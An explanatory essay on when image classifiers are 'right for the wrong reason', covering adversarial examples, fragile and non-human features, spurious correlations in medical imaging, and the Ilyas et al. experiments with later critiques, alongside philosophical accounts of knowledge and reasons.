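# When a Model Is Right for Reasons People Do Not Share: Fragile and Non-Human Features in Machine Learning

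## What it means to be right for the wrong reason

In machine learning, a model is right for the wrong reason when it gives the correct answer because of a pattern it should not have relied on. Researchers make this complaint mostly about classifiers, programs that sort photographs, medical scans or emails into categories. Some classifiers owe their high accuracy to patterns that people cannot see, cannot name or would never use, and some of those patterns stop working when someone changes the input by an amount too small to notice. Neither fact obviously makes a pattern a wrong reason. Deciding whether it does takes both machine learning and philosophy, since philosophers have long argued about what it means to hold a true belief on good grounds.

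### Classifiers and features

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. One classifier might tell handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. Its input is a small image, stored as a list of numbers giving the darkness of each pixel, and its output is "3" or "7". Programmers collect many correctly labeled images, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time to reduce its errors on those images, without anyone writing rules about curves and strokes.

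A program could do well on its training images by memorising them, so researchers hold back some of the labelled images, the test set, and count the share that the finished classifier gets right. This share, the test accuracy, estimates how often the classifier will be right on new inputs of the same kind. Test images normally come from the same source as training images, so high test accuracy does not guarantee similar accuracy on images from elsewhere or images that someone has tampered with. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tried a simple classifier on 3s and 7s, and it got only 1.6% of them wrong. Their classifier, a logistic regression, multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products, and answers according to whether the sum is above or below a threshold.

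A feature is any measurable pattern in the input. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define it as a function that takes an input and returns a number. How furry an image looks is a feature. So is the darkness of the top left pixel, and so is a weighted sum of ten thousand pixels that corresponds to nothing anyone has named. Write the two possible labels as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and rescale each feature $f$ so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if, for some positive number $\rho$,

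$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho,$$

which means that the feature tends to be high when the label is $+1$ and low when it is $-1$. In their model a classifier is a weighted vote of such features, and training gives weight to whatever correlates with the label. Nothing in the procedure separates a tail or a pair of ears from any other pattern that predicts equally well.

Some useful features are also robust. To test for this, Ilyas and colleagues imagine an opponent who may change each input by any amount $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$, and who always picks the change that hurts the feature most. The feature is robust if it still points to the correct label on average, for some positive $\gamma$:

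$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. As an invented example, suppose a fur score has an average agreement of 0.5 with the label "cat", and a faint pattern of pixels has an agreement of 0.6. Ordinary training gives the pixel pattern at least as much weight as the fur score. Now suppose the opponent alters every pixel imperceptibly. If this can change the fur score by no more than 0.1, its agreement is still 0.4 in the worst case. If it can change the pixel pattern's value by 2, the agreement can drop to $0.6 - 2 = -1.4$, and the pattern then points to the wrong label.

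### The panda and the gibbon

The best-known demonstration of such an opponent at work dates from 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph of a panda and gave it to GoogLeNet, then a leading image classifier. For each number in the image, they calculated which direction of change would increase the network's error, and they moved every number one tiny step in that direction. In symbols, the change was

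$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the error that training tries to reduce, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and the step $\epsilon$ was 0.007. That step is about the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. To a person the picture had not changed. GoogLeNet now labelled it a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, as the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts. (Confidence here is a number that the network produces along with its label. It is not a measured rate of being right.) The altered panda is an adversarial example: an input that someone has changed very slightly, on purpose, so that a model mislabels it while people see no relevant difference.

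Goodfellow and colleagues used arithmetic to explain why such a small change matters. If a classifier multiplies $n$ input numbers by weights with average magnitude $m$ and adds the results, changing every input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the total will raise it by $\epsilon m n$. With 100,000 inputs, an average magnitude of 0.01 and a change of 0.007, the total rises by 7. In a logistic regression, that is enough to turn odds of a thousand to one against a class into roughly even odds. Each change is negligible, but they all push the total the same way. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects mostly cancel out.

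Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s. When they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the distance between "no ink" and "ink", the digits remained easy for a person to read, but the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The added pattern consisted of the signs of the model's weights, and a person looking at it would not readily guess that it had anything to do with 3s and 7s.

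"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) argued that even classifiers that do excellently on the test set are not learning the true concepts that determine the label. It compared them to a Potemkin village, a row of sham house-fronts that looks fine from the road. Five years later, Ilyas and colleagues found that fragile features alone were enough to classify new, unaltered images. They called adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon" because the features do predict the label, and their fragility looks strange only in light of a human idea of which images count as similar.

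### Three meanings of "reason"

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "reason", which has at least three meanings. In the causal sense, a reason is whatever brought a belief or an output about. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey article in *Philosophy Compass*, gives the example of Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has them, but it is not *her* reason, because she has none. In the second sense, a reason is a consideration that a thinker takes as grounds. Bobby, in the same article, thinks he will be reunited with an old friend because he read it in a fortune cookie. The cookie's message is his reason, but it is a bad one because it is not a reason in the third sense, a fact that really does support the conclusion, whether or not anyone notices it.

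When people accuse each other of being right for the wrong reason, they usually mean that the reasons in the second and third senses differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but she does so because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The same can happen with beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes Arthur, who justifiedly believes two things from which a third follows, but comes to believe the third by wishful thinking instead of inferring it from the other two.

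A classifier such as GoogLeNet has no beliefs, so the second sense fits it badly. On the usual accounts, a consideration is someone's reason only if that person has a mental state that represents it, and on some accounts the person must also treat it as support. It is not enough for the consideration to cause the belief. *Epistemic Reasons II* describes a man named Wilt whose belief that the lettuce has wilted sustains, through a neural malfunction, his belief that the Patriots will win twelve games. The lettuce is plainly not his reason for the forecast. The philosopher John Turri proposes to rule out such cases by requiring that the causing come from a settled habit of the thinker. A classifier comes closer than Wilt to meeting this requirement, since the same weights act on every image and respond to a given feature in a regular way, but it still has no belief that the feature could be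 the basis of.

The other two senses apply easily. Some pattern in the pixels caused the output, and researchers can look for it. Whether that pattern supports the label depends on facts about pandas, gibbons and photographs, and not on whether a thinker is involved, just as smoke is evidence of fire even in an empty forest. For a classifier, then, "wrong reason" has to mean that the pattern that caused the output does not support the label. The altered panda is an easy case, because the pattern pointed to "gibbon" and the animal was a panda. Unaltered photographs are harder, because a pattern just as strange to human eyes may have helped produce the correct answer, and a useful feature by definition correlates with that answer.

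### The stopped clock

A correct answer can still have something wrong with it, and the standard example is older than machine learning. Hetherington (2018), in *Knowing What Knowing Is*, retells it from Bertrand Russell's 1948 book. Someone walks past a wall clock that reads 9:12 and believes it. The time is in fact 9:12, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. The belief is true, and the person has decent evidence for it, since clocks are usually right. Yet most people would hesitate to say that the person *knows* the time.

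Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, used this kind of case to argue against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, traces philosophers' search for such exact definitions to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. Gettier's argument assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that whatever a person correctly deduces from a justified belief is justified too. He describes Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His conclusion is true and justified, but it is not knowledge, because what makes it true has nothing to do with his evidence.

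In both stories the belief is true by luck, even though Smith and the passer-by have real evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* has a case closer to machine learning, in which even the evidence is all true. Pete knows that his brand of match has always lit when struck, so he expects the next one to light. That match is defective, but a freak burst of radiation ignites it just as he strikes, so his belief is true by accident.

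A stopped clock would fail any reasonable test because its hands no longer depend on the time. A twelve-hour dial stuck at 9:12, checked at a random minute of the day, is right about once in 720 tries. A feature that helps a classifier sort thousands of new images correctly does vary with the label. A fairer comparison is a clock that keeps good time until somebody bumps the shelf, and it is much less clear that a person who reads that clock before the bump fails to know the time.

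Reliabilism, a theory of justification that Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified when the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. The believer need not be able to say what the process is or why it works. The philosopher David Armstrong had already compared such beliefs to the readings of a good thermometer, a comparison that helps here because neither a thermometer nor a classifier has opinions. But "mostly true" can refer to what actually happens or to what would happen if things were a little different. In the first sense, the classifier of 3s and 7s does very well, since it is right 98.4% of the time. In the second sense, the result depends on which differences count. Philosophers have developed this worry into a condition called safety. If small changes made by an opponent count, the same classifier is right 1% of the time.

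### Fragile features and unfamiliar ones

A pattern can be fragile or non-human without being both, but both sides of the dispute over the panda tend to treat the two properties as the same. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as brittle and "(thus) incomprehensible to humans", and Buckner explains "non-robust" as meaning that people cannot recognise the features.

A feature that people rely on can be non-robust. Pharmacists use the decimal point on a handwritten prescription to tell 1.0 mg from 10 mg, but a small smudge can hide it, or a speck of dirt can add one, without changing the dose the doctor intended. A feature can also be robust and non-human, in the sense that people do not perceive it. Imagine two species of yellow flower that look identical to the eye, but one has a large dark patch visible only in ultraviolet light. A classifier that uses an ultraviolet camera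 can tell them apart by the patch, and changing every pixel slightly will not make the patch disappear. People could see the patch too on a screen that shows ultraviolet as blue, so whether a feature counts as non-human can depend on people's equipment.

Robustness also depends on which changes are permitted, and people choose that set. Goodfellow and colleagues justified their choice in two ways. One argument was that a change too small for the sensor or file format to record should not affect the label, a standard based on the instrument rather than on human vision. For the handwritten digits, where the changes were much larger, they relied on human judgment instead, pointing out that people could still read the digits.

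Evidence also suggests that many fragile features are less alien than they look. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some non-robust features respond to small patterns that seem meaningless alone but are entangled with the patterns behind robust, meaningful features. Others are dataset artefacts with no such connection. If that is right, an odd-looking perturbation is poor evidence that the feature it exploits is unrelated to what people see.

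What, if anything, is wrong with relying on a feature that predicts the label well on new data but is fragile, unfamiliar to people, or both? One possible answer is the human standard, which counts a model's reason as good only if people use it or could recognise it. This standard accepts the decimal point but rejects the ultraviolet patch until someone builds the screen that makes it visible. A rule against fragile features accepts the patch and rejects the decimal point. Both rejections seem wrong, because the pharmacist reads the prescription correctly and the patch does distinguish the two flowers.

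## How researchers decide that a feature is the wrong one

When machine learning researchers reject a feature, they usually call its link to the label a spurious correlation. Statisticians use that term for a correlation that is not causal. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026), a study of what machine learning researchers mean by the term, gives the example of the height of the tide and the brightness of the night. These are spuriously correlated in the statistical sense because the moon drives both and neither affects the other, but a model could still predict the tides fairly well from the light.

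Bell, who works at an AI company, and Wang, a sociologist, searched a database of academic papers for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut". They kept papers that had at least one citation and a free PDF, which left 713. From these they drew 200 at random and threw out weak preprints and irrelevant papers, such as those about "shortcut connections" inside networks. That left 49, and they added 16 more from the bibliographies. They each read all 65, noted why each paper objected to the correlations it discussed, and then compared notes. In a second round they went through the other 513 papers with a research assistant and kept 222, for a total of 287. Only 12 of the 287 used a causal definition. Most of the rest appealed to one or more of four grounds:

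| Ground | The model should use only correlations that... | Papers (of 287) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | hold on unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |

### The four grounds

Researchers also judge a feature by its relevance to the task, which depends on the labels in the dataset. Izmailov and colleagues, in a 2022 paper from the sample, describe spurious features as "not inherently relevant to the learning problem". For photographs, researchers usually take this to mean that only the object is relevant, not the background. Singla and Feizi noticed that flowers often appear in the insect pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and called the flowers spurious because a flower is not part of an insect.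 Bell and Wang respond with an ImageNet picture labelled "tench", which shows a person posing with a freshly caught fish. The person is irrelevant only because the list of labels includes tench but not anglers.

By the criterion of generalisability, a correlation is spurious if it breaks down on new data. Ghosal and colleagues (2022) write of "misleading heuristics" that "do not hold in general". But no correlation holds in every conceivable setting. A feature might still work on photographs from another city and fail on photographs from another continent. Researchers who use this criterion therefore need to list the settings that matter, and Bell and Wang found that they rarely do.

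The human-likeness papers compare the model with people directly. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) criticised classifiers that identify animals by texture and ignore shape, because this fails to capture object recognition "as it is understood for human vision". Bell and Wang object that it is unclear whose vision should be the standard, since psychologists have studied mostly Western participants and some of their findings about visual perception differ elsewhere. They also object that many developers want systems that outperform people, at medical diagnosis for example, and there is little reason to expect such systems to use only the cues that people use.

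Researchers can reject a feature because using it causes harm, even when its correlation with the label is stable. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups predict abuse. A filter that learns this will also flag innocent posts in which people mention their own identity. Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) attribute this kind of error to an "overreliance on spurious correlations", although the correlation is neither a coincidence nor likely to disappear on new data.

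Researchers often mix different reasons for calling a feature wrong. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of remedies, calls backgrounds and textures "non-essential", which is a judgement of relevance. The next sentence calls such features spurious for a different reason, that they change when the data change. The survey's formal definition describes the spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. That can't be true of the training data, since a model picks up these attributes because they predict the label there.

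Bell and Wang's study is good evidence of what researchers mean by "spurious", especially since the second round found no fifth ground, but it can't show whether the researchers are right. Generalisability appears in more than twice as many papers as human-likeness, which measures only how popular each ground is. The search terms also bias the sample. Someone who thinks a strange pattern is a good basis for prediction has little reason to call it spurious, so the study probably missed most of the people who would defend such patterns. Bell and Wang note that they read published papers and did not observe laboratories, and that their list of grounds may be incomplete.

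### The metal token

Bell and Wang apply their four grounds to a medical case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored each network by the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so a network could score well by identifying where an X-ray came from. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861.

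Zech and colleagues then trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. They made heatmaps for this network, which colour each region of an image by how much it contributes to the output. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. The token was one of many cues. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Zech and colleagues reasonably infer that a pneumonia network could exploit such cues, but they didn't show one using the token. Bell and Wang, like Ye and colleagues, retell the result as if the pneumonia network had used it.

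Suppose a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays relies on a token in the image that reveals which hospital took it. Someone who objects that the token is irrelevant to pneumonia would crop it out, or blank out everything except the lungs. This may not help much when most of the image also reveals the hospital. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) reports that whether blanking helped depended on the network and the diagnostic task.

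Researchers worried about generalisability could leave the token in the X-rays and change the training data instead. Zech and colleagues chose patients so that 5% had pneumonia at each hospital, which meant the token no longer helped predict pneumonia. The scores were 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they set the rates at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for NIH, the scores were 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

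One objection to a feature is that people would not use it. No radiologist would diagnose pneumonia from a metal token, so the natural remedy is to train the network to look where radiologists look. But doctors do use information from outside the lungs. A doctor who knows that a third of the X-rays from a certain ward show pneumonia would be sensible to take that into account. A network that recognises the ward from the token is doing something similar, though its use of the ward is harder to see.

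If the concern is harm, the remedy is to find out which patients the network fails and to restrict or change its use. This concern can rule out even cues that generalise well. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. Many X-rays of the condition therefore show a tube, and a network that detects tubes might score well at every hospital, but in an emergency department it would miss patients not yet treated.

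### Training a network to look where people look

Some researchers build the human standard into training itself. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) say that a model deserves the description in their title only if its rules generalise well and also conform to experts' knowledge. Their method enforces the second condition in the hope that the first will follow. For each training image $n$, a person marks the pixels $d$ that should not matter by setting $A_{nd} = 1$, and training then minimises

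$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

The first term rewards right answers. In it, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct label and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives label $k$. The middle term is the penalty, which applies only to the marked pixels. Its derivative measures how much the output would shift if pixel $d$ changed slightly. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small.

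Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square added in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images the shade was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. A network trained with the squares marked as irrelevant got about 96% of the test images right, the same as a network trained on images without the squares.

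Ross and colleagues knew that the square in this experiment was a decoy because they had put it there. In another experiment, they made tiny coloured images that a network could always classify correctly by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Ordinary training consistently produced the corner rule, and penalising the corners made the network switch to the top-row rule, even though the corner rule was just as accurate. The penalty steers a network away from whatever pixels people mark, whether or not they have a good reason to mark them.

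Results on real images are more mixed. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) tried the 2017 penalty on photographs of skin lesions, where irrelevant features such as bandages can help predict the diagnosis. The penalty raised accuracy on the network's worst group of images from 51.7% to 63.0%, but lowered average accuracy across groups from 82.0% to 72.5%, because the network became insensitive to the lesion as well as to its surroundings. Ghitu and colleagues attribute this to the derivative that the penalty uses, which a tiny change to the image can alter drastically. Their own method also checks altered versions of each image and penalises the largest derivative it finds. One variant reached 78.2% on the worst group and 87.3% on average.

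Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) made the most careful recent comparison, and their results are less encouraging. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, they pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and added one of three decoys: a coloured square, a telltale background or a tint over the whole image. Penalising evidence outside the clothes, or rewarding heatmaps for matching the clothes, raised the share of the heatmap that fell on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with scrambled decoys by at most 1.6 points. That figure is probably too high, because they chose the penalty strength that did best on the scrambled images. Training on extra copies with everything but the clothes blanked out raised accuracy on the scrambled images by up to 4.8 points. These gains often came with lower accuracy on images where the decoy was still a good predictor.

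In medical imaging, a network's heatmap can also shift substantially with little change in performance. *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) used chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. In one network, a training penalty raised the share of the heatmap inside the boxes from 14.0% to 62.5%, while a standard measure of classification accuracy rose only from 0.690 to 0.692. Of the four networks tested, three improved slightly on that measure and one got worse. All the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment did not test performance at other hospitals.

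In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) started from the assumption that networks generalise badly because they rely on the wrong parts of an image. Training with experts' markings helped when the test data differed from the training data, but the networks whose heatmaps agreed best with the experts did not reliably generalise best. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular part of the image, which fits the finding that the hospital can be identified from most regions of an X-ray.

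A heatmap may also be a poor guide to what a network uses. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) make this point with brain scans in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained a network to keep its heatmaps consistent when the image was flipped or cropped, and the share of the heatmap inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. They then tested whether the heatmaps showed what the network used, by removing or restoring the regions the heatmaps ranked most important and measuring how the output changed. One measure improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

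### Where a fragile feature stands

By definition, a non-robust feature generalises to new images of the usual kind but fails on images that an attacker has altered. Researchers have to test whether it also works on images from another hospital or camera.

Whether a fragile feature counts as non-human depends on which changes to the input researchers allow. If people can't see any of the allowed changes, as in the panda example, the feature can switch from one label to another without anyone noticing. Such a feature is non-human by definition, because people can't knowingly be relying on it. If visible changes are allowed, a fragile feature can still be one that people use, such as a decimal point on a prescription that a smudge could hide.

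Researchers can't test whether a feature is relevant until someone states the task. A faint pattern of pixels that predicts "cat" is relevant if the task is to predict the label, but may be irrelevant if the task is to recognise a cat by its body. The harm a feature does depends on how people use the classifier. Spammers rewrite their emails to get past filters, so a fragile feature is a serious weakness in a spam filter, but it may do no damage in a program that sorts a museum's old photographs.

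## Experiments showing that fragile image features predict correctly

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain fragile features that predict well, and whether classifiers learn them. They altered training images so that, as far as they could manage, only fragile features agreed with the labels. They then trained new classifiers on those images and tested them on ordinary photographs.

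### A sturdy feature and a fragile one

In their framework a classifier adds up weighted features and answers with the sign of the total:

$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f \cdot f(x)\Big).$$

A useful feature agrees with the label on average, and it is non-robust if an opponent who makes only permitted changes can turn it around, so that on average it points to the wrong label. (The definition also admits artificial mixtures of a robust pattern with useless noise, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.)

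Here is an invented example with two features. Feature A is always $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label 90% of the time. Feature B equals 0.1 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. B has the wrong sign only when the noise is more than two standard deviations against the label, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. A's average agreement with the label is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. B's values are small, but after rescaling to variance 1 its average agreement is about 0.89, so B is the more useful feature.

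If an opponent can shift each feature by up to 0.2, an A of $+1$ can fall to 0.8, which has the same sign, so A is robust and still right 90% of the time. The same shift lowers B's average for a positive label from 0.1 to $-0.1$, so B is not robust and is now right 2.3% of the time.

Ordinary training lowers the average error on the training images without accounting for how the error would change if the images were altered. With the usual logistic error, the best weight for A is the logarithm of its odds of being right, $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. The best weight for B is $2 \times 0.1 / 0.05^2 = 80$. A typical B of 0.1 therefore adds 8 to the total, compared with 2.2 from A, so A affects the answer only when B is near zero. Together they are right 98.8% of the time, but this falls to about 5% if the opponent shifts both by 0.2.

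The standard remedy is adversarial training, or robust training. It minimises the worst error that an opponent could cause on each image,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on one image and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes. In the example, the opponent can move B by 0.1 towards zero whichever label is correct. B then looks the same for both labels and carries no information, so the best available classifier uses A alone. It is right 90% of the time, and the 8.8 points it gives up are the price of ignoring B.

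### Three rebuilt training sets

Ilyas and colleagues used trained classifiers as filters, because photographs do not come with a list of features from which the fragile ones can be deleted. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and ship, and with restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet that they sorted into nine broad groups such as dog, bird and insect.

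To make the first, "robustified" set, they robustly trained a classifier and used its last internal layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its answer. For each training image, they picked another at random, whatever its class, and gradually adjusted it until it produced nearly the same numbers in that layer. They then gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Any feature that the robust classifier did not use should stay as it was in the random starting image, where it has no connection with the label.

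A new classifier trained in the ordinary way on the robustified CIFAR-10 images got 85.4% of ordinary test images right. Its accuracy fell to 48.2% when an opponent made small changes to the test images, and to 21.9% when the limit on changes was doubled. The corresponding figures were 95.3%, 4.5% and 0% for ordinary training on ordinary images, and 90.8%, 82.5% and 70.9% for robust training. Because the new classifier was trained in the ordinary way, its gain in robustness had to come from the images.

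Ilyas and colleagues repeated the construction with an ordinary classifier as the filter. The resulting pictures mostly resembled their starting images, so their labels looked wrong to people. A classifier trained on them still got 87.7% of ordinary test images right, but almost none after small changes to those images.

The robustified set has not held up as well as the rest of the work. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, rebuilt it with a different limit on the attacker, a cap on the change to each pixel. At a cap where a robustly trained classifier still got 61.6% right, the classifier trained on robustified images got 2.0%. When they used this second classifier to filter images again, the new images still looked like their starting images and not like their labels. They conclude that fragile features had survived the filtering. Li,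 Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also found limited robustness when they attacked such classifiers with a stronger method. The robustified set is therefore poor evidence that the two kinds of feature can be separated cleanly. The evidence that fragile features predict correctly comes mainly from the other two sets.

To build the random-label set, Ilyas and colleagues

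1. trained a classifier in the ordinary way;
2. picked a target class at random for each training image;
3. changed the image slightly, until the classifier assigned it to the target class;
4. stored the changed image with the target class as its label.

A photograph of a cat might be labeled "ship" while still looking like a cat. A new classifier was trained only on these images, then tested on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

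The deterministic-label set differs in the second step. The target is always the next class in the list, so in CIFAR-10 every cat gets the label "deer". This makes the test much harder, because the visible content, which is unrelated to the label in the random-label set, now perfectly predicts a wrong label. A classifier that learned what cats look like from this set would call every cat in the test set a deer and score close to zero.

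Crawford and colleagues repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often each classifier was right on ordinary test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Random-label | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Deterministic-label | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The baseline for the ImageNet scores is higher, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories in the subset are dog breeds. If the test images follow the same proportions, a program that always answered "dog" would be right about 58% of the time. This makes 64.4% look less impressive, although training on the deterministic-label set should not have made a classifier favour "dog", since every dog image in that set had another label.

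The example with A and B shows how a classifier can learn the right answer from wrong labels. Suppose someone shifts B by 0.2 in every image so that it points to the opposite label, then relabels the image with that opposite label. B now matches the new label 97.7% of the time, while A, which has barely moved, differs from it 90% of the time. Training gives B a large positive weight and A a small negative one. On ordinary images, B usually outweighs A, and the classifier is right about 93% of the time. A classifier trained only on A would learn the rule backwards and be right 10% of the time.

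Ilyas and colleagues found that their deterministic-label CIFAR-10 classifier gave the correct label for 43.7% of the test images and the shifted label ("deer" for a cat) for only 16.2%. When they built the deterministic-label set with a robust classifier, which responds little to fragile features, the classifier trained on it gave the correct label for 5.8% and the shifted label for 65.5%. They also tested their original classifiers on photographs that other researchers had collected to resemble CIFAR-10. The random-label classifier got 55% right and the deterministic-label classifier 44%, so the original results were not specific to one heavily used test set.

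### Leakage and distillation

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the classifier trained on random labels might have learned from robust features. A small change to an image can't reverse a robust feature, but it can shift one slightly. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and can be changed by at most 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is at first uncorrelated with them. But each image labeled "cat" is then changed to raise the feature by 0.1, and each image labeled "dog" is changed to lower it by 0.1. The average agreement between feature and label rises from 0 to 0.1, which is enough for a classifier to learn that high values mean "cat". It will then label ordinary cats correctly using a robust feature.

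To measure how much robust features leak into the random-label set, Goh took the ten features of a simple robust classifier, each a weighted sum of pixels whose robustness he could prove, and trained a new classifier on the set using only those features. It classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Goh compares this with 88%, which seems to be the restricted ImageNet score; the CIFAR-10 score was 63.3%. Guessing would give 10%, so the leak explains at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance. It could explain more, since more complicated robust features might also leak. Ilyas and colleagues got a similar score, 25.2%, by training on a random-label set built with a robust classifier.

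Goh ran the same test on the deterministic-label set and got 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, as one would expect if the robust features there point to the wrong class. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed this set partly because of the worry about leakage. Goh agrees that fragile features plausibly account for most of that set's 43.7% accuracy. The leakage objection holds for the random-label scores, which overstate what fragile features can do alone, but not for the deterministic-label score.

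Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different problem, which is that a trained classifier helped choose the changes to the images in these sets, so the labels may carry information about that classifier. Training one network to imitate another's answers is called distillation, and Wallace showed that it can work even when all the answers are wrong. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the images, and it got 63.1% of the test images right. He then kept only the 18,768 training images it had got wrong, with their pixels unchanged, and labeled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these images and labels got 49.7% of the test images right.

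He also used a network that read handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy to label pictures of clothing as digits. It labeled a dress "8", for example. A second network, trained only on the clothing pictures and those labels, correctly read 91.04% of real handwritten digits.

Engstrom and colleagues agree that something passes from one network to the next, and argue that it must be features. The second network can't be copying the first one's weights, because the experiments also work when the two networks have different designs. If the first network had relied on patterns that fail on new images, the second would have picked up those patterns and failed on new images too. Engstrom and colleagues explain Wallace's first result the same way. A half-trained network might learn that green backgrounds go with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on mistakes like this learns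 to connect green with "frog", which often gives the right answer for ordinary frogs.

This reply seems right, but Wallace's experiments still limit the conclusion. A network trained on wrong labels could succeed by using a visible pattern, such as a green background, so its success alone doesn't show that the useful pattern was invisible or fragile. That inference also depends on the changes to the images being small and on the deterministic labels having made visible content predict the wrong answer. The second network also had help finding its features, because the first network had already learned them from correctly labelled photographs and picked them out. The scores show that the patterns predict the labels of new images correctly, but they are weaker evidence about how much an ordinary classifier relies on those patterns when it can also use everything else in the images.

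### Ordinary photographs and medical images

One way to study that reliance is to compare ordinary classifiers with robust ones on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 50,000 ImageNet test photographs. For one common network design, both classifiers were right on 66.1% of the photographs, both were wrong on 19.6%, only the ordinary one was right on 10.0%, and only the robust one was right on 4.3%. Across three designs and two kinds of moderately robust training, the share that only the ordinary classifier got right ranged from about 8% to 12%, and the share that only the robust one got right ranged from 4% to 5%.

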